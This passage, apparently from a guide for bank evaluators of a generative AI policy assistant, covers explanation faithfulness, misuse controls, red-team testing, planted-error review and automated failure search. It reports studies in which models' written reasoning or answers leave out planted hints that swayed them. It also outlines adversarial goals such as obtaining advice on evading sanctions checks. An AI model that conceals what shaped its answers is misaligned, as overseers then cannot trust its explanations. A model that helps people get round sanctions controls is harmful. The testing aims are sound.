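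The answers users see may be less informative than the models' reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and 0%. An evaluator should therefore ask the vendor for the full reasoning, and should not assume that a clerk who reads only the answer would notice the same influences.

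*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. Eleven models mentioned a misleading hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but these include trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one, a tag gave the wrong meaning of GDP, and the model gave the right one without mentioning the tag. That explanation may be faithful, because the tag did not affect the answer.

Mehta also told models to look for hints and report them. In one experiment, this instruction raised the share of misleading hints they followed from 30% to 53%. When there were no hints, the detector still classified 68% of responses as reporting one. But it searched for words such as "hint", so it may have counted responses that correctly said there were none.

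Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests concentrate on weaknesses that will disappear as models improve. They tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. A model made a yes-or-no judgement about a short description, such as whether an employee would leave a company, and explained it. Other models then predicted its judgement on a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

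*gain* = (*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

If predictions are 80% accurate without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information an outside observer lacks.

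Explanations misled every predictor in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The two kinds of study are compatible because an explanation can be useful on average and still omit an influence that matters. The kind of task may also make a difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. A model may need such steps to calculate a borrower's debt ratio, but it does not need them to look up a fee.

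For the policy assistant, the evaluator could add "my manager thinks it's £20" to questions about the overseas fee. If the answer changes and the explanation cites only the fee schedule, the explanation is unfaithful. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that even changes in spacing or punctuation can alter a model's output, and that existing tests rarely measure this effect separately. The evaluator should also add an irrelevant sentence, such as "my manager is on holiday", and count how often that changes the answer.

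Stated reasoning is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If the assistant writes that it relied on the manager's opinion, the evaluator has something to investigate, but the opinion may also have affected an answer that doesn't mention the manager.

### Evidence from inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to explain outputs by studying a model's internal calculations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that used attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps from a single prompt to its response. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studies how a model generates citations, because a citation alone does not show that the cited document influenced the statement.

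A model's internal activity can reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal signals, to predict whether a model will use a planted hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a study in which probes matched a monitor that read the full reasoning, and outperformed it when applied after the model had finished reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translate a model's internal activity at each token into words, then train a classifier to detect unfaithful reasoning from those words.

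A bank's evaluator can seldom use these methods, because they require access to the network itself, not just to the vendor's interface. Findings from an open model may not apply, because the vendor's model may work differently. Probes also make mistakes, so someone would have to measure their error rate on the bank's own kind of question. Even with access, an evaluator in late 2026 could expect leads about particular outputs, not a complete account of what the system will do. The evaluator can ask whether the vendor has done such work and what it found, but should treat the reply as a vendor's claim unless someone independent has checked it.

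### Whether testing can replace explanation

Even taken together, this evidence does not provide a global explanation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider global explainability a much harder problem than local explainability and suspect that it may need a new definition for generative models. They suggest behavioural testing as one direction, using chosen sets of questions, such as the capability grid described earlier, to profile the system's behaviour.

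Google's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, goes further by asking regulators to consider grounding (tying a model's answers to trusted sources) and outcome-based tests in addition to explainability. It would prioritize ongoing testing and monitoring over explainability when judging whether a model as a whole is sound. Google has a commercial interest in this position because it sells generative models to banks, along with tools for grounding and evaluating them, and the models would be easier to sell if rules demanded less explanation. Several of the paper's footnotes link to Google's own product pages.

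The argument still has some force. An error rate directly measures what the bank cares about, while a plausible but unfaithful explanation may make staff trust a bad answer. Any explanation short enough for people to follow must also leave out almost everything about a model with billions of parameters.

But outcome tests cover only the conditions the evaluator tries. An assistant that answered the loan question from its training text would pass every test until the policy changed. Grounding would not prevent the £20 answer either, since the bank supplied the old schedule as a source. A customer who contests a decision also learns nothing about that decision from hearing that the system is right 96% of the time.

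*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, published in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, makes a related proposal to use measures such as stability and variation between prompts as evidence that a model's reasoning is reliable. These measures can expose unreliable reasoning, but they don't prove that reasoning is reliable because, as with hallucination, a system can be consistently wrong.

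The disagreement is partly about which tests to run. Deleting a passage or planting a hint is a behavioural test, but it also provides evidence about causes. Such tests can show that the assistant generally follows the bank's documents, which gives the evaluator some reason to expect it to follow the next version. Marking any number of answers right or wrong cannot provide that reason.

Regulators have not settled how explainable a model must be. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most commercial language models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could allow a model that is somewhat less explainable than required if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank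 would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions.

### What an evaluator can require

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend matching the required explanation to the risk of the use. For the invented bank, that might mean:

| Risk of the use | Example | What the evaluator can fairly require |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafting internal emails | A description of the system's design and data, with no explanation of single outputs |
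| Moderate | Answering questions about fees and cards | A citation that the clerk can open for every policy statement, measured citation precision and recall, and a deletion test on a sample |
| High | Answering questions about powers of attorney or sanctions | The same evidence for each topic, plus tests with every copy deleted, altered documents and planted hints, and a specialist who reads the cited policy before anyone acts |
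| Highest | Deciding whether a customer gets a loan | Reasons that the customer can check and contest, from a model simple enough for people to follow its rules |

The highest level is outside the assistant's approved purpose. If the bank wanted a language model to help with loan decisions, a simple scorecard could make the decision and supply the reasons, and the language model could explain them in a letter in plain English. The evaluator would check that each letter contained the scorecard's reasons and no others.

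At every level, it would be unfair to demand a complete account of how the language model produces its answers, because even the vendor cannot provide one. If the bank will not accept a use without one, it should choose a simpler model or leave the work to people.

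## Checking for wrongful use and testing the controls against it

An assistant can pass the tests for error, hallucination and explanation and still cause harm, because people can use it for the wrong task or trust its answers too readily. The evaluator therefore has to find out how staff could misuse the system and whether the bank's controls would prevent it.

### Four kinds of wrongful use

| Kind | Example at the invented bank |
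|---|---|
| Honest use outside the approved purpose | A clerk asks whether to lift a particular customer's fraud hold |
| Use without permission or training | A temporary worker borrows a colleague's account and doesn't know that the assistant makes mistakes |
| Excessive trust | A clerk reads out the £20 fee without opening the fee schedule |
| Deliberate abuse | An employee asks how to word a payment so that it escapes a sanctions check |

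Each kind of wrongful use needs its own test. A clerk who strays outside the approved purpose will usually accept a refusal, whereas someone with bad intentions will try again. A clerk who trusts the model too much is an approved user asking a proper question, so neither a refusal nor a login screen helps.

People are more likely to misuse a language model by honest mistake than a credit score. A scoring program takes a fixed set of figures and returns a number, so a clerk can't ask it to interpret a will. Banks can misuse scores too, such as by applying one built for credit cards to mortgages, but somebody usually has to set up a new process first. A language model accepts any request in plain words and usually gives a fluent reply. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this risk of misuse "usage risk".

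The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave staff two general-purpose chat tools and, according to its Office of Inspector General, let them use these for work involving patient information. The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools* (2026) reports that the tools had more than 15,000 users. Clinicians used them for patient documentation, although the inspector general noted that the tools "are not designed specifically for clinical use", according to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The department had not classed them as high-impact, and TechTarget quotes the inspector general's finding that it could not measure how widely staff used them in clinical work. Staff had permission to use the tools, but the permitted purpose was so broad that routine writing could turn into clinical work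 without anyone noticing.

### Two cases of misplaced trust

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a policy page that ruled out applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in Canada, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

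Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the case shows little about generative AI. It does show that a link to the right policy may not protect a company that gives a wrong answer. A customer who hears a wrong fee from a bank clerk has even less chance to check it.

The second case, which came to light in January 2026, involved professionals whose job included checking. West Midlands Police in England had recommended barring fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the force's written report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The chief constable told inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report, but another interviewee blamed a search with Microsoft Copilot. The invented match does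 not explain the local safety group's advice against admitting the fans, which came eight days before the report. But the group intended to rely on the report when it reconsidered that advice.

The existing safeguards did not keep the false match out of the report. The force had an intelligence unit that could have validated the report, but Cooke found that some of the material never passed through it. Copilot's screen also displays a warning that it "may make mistakes", as Briefly's *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake* points out. Accounts differ on whether staff had permission to use the tool. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, a speaker said that the force had not yet authorised AI, while minutes quoted by The JC record that it had already written a policy on Copilot and was still working out the training. The Home Affairs Committee's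 *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) adds that senior officers repeated inaccurate claims from Copilot to the safety group and to Parliament.

### What shows that a control works

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list six controls and expect banks to test periodically that each is both present and effective. They give examples of the controls but not of tests for effectiveness. For the invented assistant, the evidence might be:

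| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Users | An access list and training certificates | Unapproved and expired accounts fail to log in, and trained staff can tell proper requests from improper ones |
| Usage | Settings that restrict the assistant to policy questions, and a log | The assistant refuses out-of-scope questions, and people who review the log find improper requests that the evaluator planted |
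| Human review | A rule that a clerk checks each answer | Clerks catch planted errors |
| Terms-of-use notice | A warning on the screen | Clerks who see the notice check more answers than clerks who don't |
| Input | A filter on questions, or a set of approved question templates | The filter stops prohibited requests, including reworded ones, and lets proper questions through |
| Output | A filter on answers, or a limit on their length | The filter stops known bad answers and lets sound ones through |

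Training certificates show only that staff attended. To find out whether the training changed anything, the evaluator could give trained and untrained staff the same 20 situations and ask which ones they may put to the assistant. If both groups do equally well, the training has not improved staff's understanding of what they may put to the assistant.

Clear rules and training also affect whether an employer can enforce its policy. *员工用AI辅助办公，出错谁担责？* (母, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article about liability for AI-assisted work, describes a Beijing insurer that dismissed an employee for processing internal files with an outside AI tool that a manager had recommended. A court ordered the insurer to continue the employment contract and pay lost wages. A legal scholar quoted in the article notes that the insurer had no explicit ban and had provided no training.

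Access controls on the approved assistant don't stop staff from using other tools. *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach* (Pape, 2026) reports that a bank employee uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app. The evaluator should therefore check whether branch computers can reach public chatbots, and what happens if someone pastes an invented customer record into one.

A notice is easy to test because the bank can show it to a random half of the clerks. If the clerks who see it open the cited paragraph no more often than the rest, the notice may still help the bank's lawyers, but it doesn't reduce excessive trust.

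The evaluator should test the input and output filters separately, then together. Suppose each filter misses 20% of the prohibited exchanges. Together they would miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same exchanges, in which case the second filter would add nothing. The evaluator can find out which case is closer to the truth only by testing the whole system.

### The scope test

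The scope test measures whether the assistant refuses improper questions without also refusing proper ones. The improper questions need to resemble what a busy clerk might ask, because almost any system would pass a test of requests for poems. The proper questions should include some that sound improper, such as "Who can lift a fraud hold?", which is a question about policy.

The evaluator also needs a rule for responses that combine a refusal with an answer. If the assistant writes that it can't advise on individual cases but that this hold looks safe to lift, the response counts as an improper answer because the clerk has received the forbidden advice.

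The invented bank expects 4% of its 50,000 monthly questions to be out of scope. Its results are:

| Questions | Tested | Refused | Expected a month | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 200 | 184 (92%) | 2,000 | 160 improper answers |
| Proper | 400 | 12 (3%) | 48,000 | 1,440 wrong refusals |

The assistant is right more often on proper questions than on improper ones, but proper questions are so much more common that it wrongly refuses nine of them for every improper question it answers. About 44% of all refusals would be wrong. Clerks who notice this may stop taking refusals seriously, or ask a public chatbot instead.

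These monthly figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the share of out-of-scope questions answered runs from about 5% to 13%, or 100 to 250 improper answers a month. The 4% of all questions assumed to be out of scope is also an estimate. If it were 8%, the same assistant would give 320 improper answers and 1,380 wrong refusals a month.

Suppose a stricter filter halved the improper answers but doubled the wrong refusals. The bank would avoid 80 improper answers but wrongly refuse 1,440 more requests, or 18 for each improper answer avoided. As with the cautious prompt for unanswerable questions, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the avoided answers would do. The evaluator should therefore read the 16 improper answers in the test and rate their severity before anyone adjusts the filter.

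The bank can also make refusals less disruptive for staff. When the assistant declines to answer, it could show the relevant policy paragraph and name the team that makes the decision. A clerk would then often find the answer to a proper question anyway, and would know whom to call about an improper one.

### Adversarial testing

In the scope test, the evaluator assumes that users are honest. To test for deliberate abuse, the evaluator asks people to try to defeat the safeguards. The evaluator first sets them goals that would matter to the bank if achieved, such as obtaining an invented customer record planted in a test copy of the documents, or getting advice on evading a sanctions check.

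The testers should be independent of the developers. They need security skills, but someone who knows the bank's policies should help judge the results, because an outsider may not recognise which answers are dangerous. A vendor's tests can't replace this work, since they don't cover the bank's prompt, documents and filters. Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, adds that a vendor's safeguards may not match an institution's risk appetite or regulatory duties.

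The share of attempts that succeed can be misleading. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A more informative report covers, for each goal, whether the testers reached it, how many attempts and how much skill they needed, how severe the result was, and whether the bank's monitoring detected them.

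If the testers reach none of the goals, the evaluator can report how hard they tried but can't calculate an upper limit on the risk. The rule of three requires a random sample of cases, and nobody has a random sample of future attacks. After a repair, the testers should try new attacks, since blocking the earlier ones that worked may leave the underlying weakness in place.

### Testing human review with planted errors

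At the invented bank, the clerk is the last check on an answer. To measure how well this check works, the evaluator plants known errors in otherwise normal answers and counts how many the clerks catch. They catch 39 of 60, or 65%. If they catch the same share of real errors, the 4.0% error rate falls to

*error rate after review* = *error rate before review* × (1 − *share caught*) = 4.0% × 0.35 = 1.4%

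About 700 wrong answers a month would then affect customers, instead of 2,000. With only 60 planted errors, the true share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 76%, leaving 1.0% to 1.9% of answers wrong. The evaluator should also count how often clerks reject sound answers, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

The result depends on which errors the evaluator plants. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the planted errors were altered numbers, overstated claims and reversed conclusions in research papers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), they were wrong figures in financial briefs, including some from an earlier period or another company. For the bank, the equivalent errors would be last year's fee and the fee for a different account.

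Tests of the controls should also include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may also struggle to notice what is missing, such as the waiver for premium accounts. If clerks catch 80% of wrong fees but only 30% of missing exceptions, the evaluator has to weight the two rates by how often the assistant makes each mistake.

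Expert reviewers can miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a planted flaw. Reviewing a research paper is much harder than checking a fee, so this rate doesn't apply to the bank.

It also helps to record how often clerks open the cited paragraph. *Counting the Bandages* used a similar measure of effort, counting how often an AI reviewer looked up individual lines of a company's accounts. If clerks missed an error without opening the paragraph, the bank could make it more prominent. If they opened it and still missed the error, the policy may be hard to understand.

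The evaluator should run the test on simulated customer enquiries so that no planted error reaches a real customer. Clerks who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, which would make the 65% too optimistic. The evaluator needs 1,500 answers to plant 60 errors at the realistic rate of 4%. Making half the answers wrong would save time, but psychological research suggests that it would distort the result.

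### Why people miss rare errors

Breeden calls reliance on human review one of the great fallacies in discussions of AI oversight, because attention declines during long periods of monitoring, people look less carefully for things they expect to be rare, and they come to trust a system that is usually right. On this view, reviewers could become less careful as an assistant improves.

The evidence about rarity is strong, although it comes from visual tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (a very large standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift was not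 reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, a range that includes the assistant's 4% error rate. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the share of missed targets from 10% to between 30% and 40%. If clerks missed errors at the same rates, 1.2% to 1.6% of answers would still be wrong after review, but evaluators using a test with errors in half the answers would estimate only 0.4%.

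The evidence on declining attention applies less well to the bank. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the experiments behind it used signals that soon disappeared. An answer stays on the screen until the clerk has finished with it, as a scan does for a radiologist.

Experiments on trust in AI advice give mixed results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce this bias towards AI advice and sometimes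 increase trust in wrong advice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

A randomised trial published in January 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied an AI's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the AI's reports from those of doctors who had not. But the comparison did not isolate cases in which the AI was wrong, which are the cases that matter for excessive trust. A simulation published in September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, reported a sign of over-reliance.

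People can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access apparently made little use of its good advice. The evaluator should therefore measure how clerks respond to right answers as well as wrong ones.

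### Designing better review

These findings support changing how people review answers, and some changes have worked in experiments. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. Mixing in extra displays that always contained a T, and revealing it afterwards, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays. Airport screening systems already insert images of fictitious weapons into luggage scans, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

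The bank could do something similar by planting errors regularly and revealing each one immediately. But in a later experiment, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so practice with wrong fees might do little to help clerks notice missing exceptions. Feedback on every answer could even backfire, because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people received feedback after each trial, probably because it kept showing them that targets were rare.

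Other remedies have a mixed record. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, of several remedies tried in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan. Two clerks who each caught 65% of errors would together miss about 12% if their misses were independent, but they would probably tend to miss the same ones.

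Breeden, who runs an analytics company, proposes that a second AI system screen the answers before people read them. People write a list of specific statements that must be true of an acceptable answer. The second system compares each answer with the list, and people read only the doubtful ones. The second system is less likely to share the first one's biases when it checks specific statements than when it judges a general question, such as whether an answer is ethical.

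The automated grader described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, would flag 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong answers a month, along with 2,400 sound ones. Clerks would read 4,000 answers instead of 50,000, and 40% of them would contain errors instead of 4%. But 400 wrong answers would go unread. If clerks still caught only 65% of the errors they saw, they would miss another 560, for a total of 960, more than the 700 that remain when they check everything.

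The screen would therefore reduce errors only if people caught more than 81% of the errors it flagged. This is plausible, since errors would no longer be rare among the answers they checked, but the bank would need another planted-error test to find out. The bank could also keep the clerks' checks and add the screen as a warning. The test would then need to include errors the screen had missed, because clerks might stop checking answers without a warning.

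## Finding weak areas and selecting error cases for coverage

By this stage, the invented assistant has produced 41 material errors in the main test and 16 improper answers in the scope test. The evaluator must now check whether these failures concentrate in certain kinds of question and search for more failures. It then chooses a set of error cases small enough for the people who decide on deployment to read. An error case is an observed failure kept as evidence, with its input, output, severity and suspected cause.

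### Finding weak areas

A weak area is a group of similar inputs on which the system performs clearly worse than it does overall. The assistant's error rates by topic point to bereavement and sanctions. But the evaluator chose the five topics before the test, and a weak area can span several of them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early methods for finding weak groups relied on labels that people had to think of in advance. If the assistant does worse on joint accounts, which come up in every topic, the error rates by topic won't show it.

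Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest grouping questions by meaning or by linguistic features, then measuring performance on each group. To group by meaning, a program can cluster the questions' embeddings. Linguistic features might include length, misspellings or the presence of "not" and "unless".

The evaluator has to group all 600 questions, not only the 41 that went wrong, because ten errors about joint accounts would be alarming among 20 such questions but unremarkable among 150. A language model can also propose groups. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests several ways to do this, including one that shows the model only the failures and another that asks it how the failures differ from the successes. The second is safer because the failures may share a feature that every other question also has.

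An evaluator who searches through many groups will find some that look weak only by chance. Suppose the assistant had the same 6.8% chance of error on every test question, and the evaluator split the 600 questions into 30 groups of 20. There would be about a 73% chance that at least one group had an error rate of 20% or more.

The usual protection is to look for weak areas in one half of the results and check them in the other. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts groups from almost any search method, provided that this check is separate from the search. *SubROC* (2025), which looks for weak groups in models that choose between two labels, works as follows:

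1. Split the data into a search half and a validation half.
2. Find suspicious groups in the search half.
3. For each one, draw 1,000 random subsets of the validation half, with the same size and the same balance of labels as the group.
4. Count how often a random subset does as badly as the group.
5. Correct the result for the number of groups tested.

Suppose an evaluator finds five possible weak areas in the search half, one of them joint accounts. The validation half has 300 answers with 20 errors, and 4 of those errors fall among its 15 questions on joint accounts. A random set of 15 answers would contain four or more errors only about 1.2% of the time. That would be good evidence if joint accounts were the only group being tested. With five groups, the simplest correction multiplies the figure by five, to 6%, which is just above the usual 5% limit. The evaluator should then write more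 questions about joint accounts instead of declaring a weakness or dropping the idea. If most of the 15 questions were about sanctions, the random sets should have the same mix of topics. Otherwise, the result might only show that sanctions questions are hard.

A minimum group size also prevents many false alarms. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited a content moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language it could not identify and 4 of 46 safe items in English, a gap of 8 percentage points. A simulation put the chance of detecting a gap of that size with so few items at about 11%, and the audit did not count the gap as real. Chance can also hide a real weakness in a small group.

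A reliably high error rate in a group may not identify the cause, since the group may be a poor match for the real problem. *GH-ESD* (2025), which concerns models that interpret images, checks whether errors become more likely as an input fits the suspected pattern more closely. For the bank, the evaluator could test whether the model makes more errors on policies with more exceptions. If it fails more often with three exceptions than with one, and more often with one than with none, the exceptions are probably part of the problem.

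### Searching for more failures

Once the evaluator suspects a weakness, a program can look for further examples. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, used an evolutionary search, which breeds new test questions from those that caused the worst answers. They described each question by its content (such as the type of restaurant), its style (such as slang) and its perturbations (such as missing words). The search then runs in a loop:

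1. Choose 20 random combinations of features.
2. Have a language model write a question for each.
3. Put the questions to the system and have an automated grader score the answers.
4. Select combinations that led to bad answers, swap features between them and change a few at random.
5. Test the new combinations, keep the 20 that did most damage and repeat until time runs out.

For example, the program might combine a request for an Italian restaurant rated 4 with one for a German bar rated 5 to produce a request for an Italian bar rated 5. Testing every combination would be impractical, because the navigation tests alone allowed more than 11 million.

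The researchers tested six language models on unsafe requests and two car assistants, one of them an industrial system from BMW, on recommending places to visit. They compared STELLAR with random search, with a method that covers combinations of four features at a time, and, for unsafe requests, with an existing tool called ASTRAL. STELLAR found up to 4.3 times as many failures as these methods, and 2.5 times as many on average. On unsafe requests, the share of STELLAR's tests that failed ranged from 27% for GPT-5-Chat to 80% for Mistral 7B.

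An experienced tester at BMW reviewed nine types of failure from the industrial system and considered all of them realistic. The company's earlier testing had not revealed two of them. In one, a distorted request made the assistant misread a name and look for an "ae supermarket". In the other, the assistant told the user which technical filter to apply. The individual failures are less certain than the types because the automated grader matched people's judgements only moderately well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of real failures it flags, was 0.79 for unsafe requests and 0.71 for navigation.

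Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, took a different approach, based on a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. ProbeLLM arranges its test questions in a tree, in which each question can lead to new ones. It has two ways to extend the tree. A "macro" step writes a question on a subject unlike those already covered, and a "micro" step makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name. The program decides where to go next by giving each branch a score:

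*score* = *E*/*N* + *β* √(ln *M* / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of times the program has tried the branch, *E* is the number of failures it found there, *M* is the number of tries at the level above, and *β* sets how much the program favours branches it has tried less often. If *β* is 0.5 and *M* is 12, a branch with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, while one with 1 failure in 2 tries scores 1.06. The program explores the second branch even though its failure rate is lower, because two tries are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

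The researchers started from five public benchmarks and ran 100 steps on each, for 12 models. Between 31% and 90% of the resulting questions produced a wrong answer. They compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on one small Llama model:

| Method | Share of questions answered wrongly | Share of failures that fitted no group |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 71–90% | 37% |
| AutoDetect | 38–67% | 61% |
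| PAIR | 35–46% | 77% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with PAIR is a little unfair, because PAIR was built to break safeguards, not to map weaknesses. ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure than the benchmarks it started from. For four models, the benchmark failures formed 2 to 6 groups, while broadly similar numbers of ProbeLLM failures formed 10 to 19.

Some of the failures ProbeLLM records may be false because its reference answers are wrong. It writes these answers as well as the questions, and checks them with web searches and calculations. Human reviewers accepted about 94% of the answers. If the other 6% were wrong, up to about one in six recorded failures could be false for a model with a 36% failure rate. The method also requires questions with definite answers, so it would suit questions about the bank's fees better than requests to explain a bereavement policy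 tactfully.

Because both programs look for trouble, the evaluator should store their results with the targeted set.

### Many failures or different failures

A search that rewards failure tends to find the same error repeatedly. If it turned up a question for which the bank's assistant misquotes the overseas payment fee, it might produce 200 versions of that question. Deleting last year's fee schedule would fix all 200 errors, and the evaluator would have learned little more from them than from the first.

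The STELLAR team (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues) addressed this in September 2026 in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They added an archive of earlier failures and rewarded new questions for being unlike anything in it. Each round, the program also replaces some of its least successful questions with new ones. The simpler version picks the replacements at random, while the "greedy" version draws a batch of candidates for each place and takes the one furthest from the archive.

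They ran more than a million tests on five systems, adding two assistants that control car functions such as windows and heating. To measure variety, they pooled the failures from every method and grouped them by the similarity of their questions and answers. They then drew equally many failures from each method and counted the share of groups that appeared. The table shows average failures per two-hour run and this share for four of the systems:

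| System | Failures: STELLAR | Greedy diverse search | Random | Groups reached: STELLAR | Greedy diverse search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

STELLAR always found the most failures but never the greatest variety. The diverse search reached more groups but found between a quarter and almost half fewer failures. On the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype, the methods each reached 95% or 96% of the groups.

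Random testing reached 78% of the groups on average across all five systems, the same as the greedy search, even though it usually found far fewer failures. In the original STELLAR experiment, random search reached more groups than STELLAR for four of the six models tested on unsafe requests.

These percentages come from samples of equal size, so they measure variety per failure. That is the right measure for an evaluator who has time to read 50 failures. An evaluator who could process every failure might learn more from STELLAR, since its larger total could include rare kinds of failure that a small sample misses. The bank could sensibly begin with random and diverse searches, then use a narrower search to find the limits of each weakness that matters.

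### Selecting the error cases

The evaluator now has more failures than anyone will read, and needs a rule for choosing among them.

The evaluator should remove near-duplicates. STELLAR treats two questions as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. The evaluator should also compare the answers, because the model can fail in different ways on two almost identical questions. It also needs to record how many copies it removed, because eleven clerks asking the same thing in a representative sample is evidence that the problem is common.

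**Evaluators should sort errors by kind and by suspected cause.** Different kinds of error can share a cause. For example, the assistant might quote an old fee in one answer and ask for a form the bank has withdrawn in another, and both errors could come from outdated documents. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source language models, lists 33 symptoms and 27 causes separately. Two people independently labelled a random fifth of the failures, agreed on a set of categories, and then tried them on new failures until they needed no more categories.

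When an answer contains several mistakes, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) has a language model label the first major error that led to the wrong result. For the bank, a misread policy that caused four further mistakes would then count as one fault instead of five.

The number of kinds of error depends on who sorts them. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the categories that researchers choose from the underlying failure modes, which nobody can observe directly, and adds that a single repair typically addresses several categories. An evaluator could treat "wrong fee" as one kind or split it into outdated fees, fees for the wrong account and fees with a missing waiver. Splitting is useful if the three would need different repairs.

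**A person should check the groups.** Programs tend to group failures by subject, so a misread fee and an invented fee may end up together. ProbeLLM reduces this problem by adding a description of the error to each question before computing the embedding. Five reviewers then checked the groups with an intruder test, in which they saw five failures, four from one group and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

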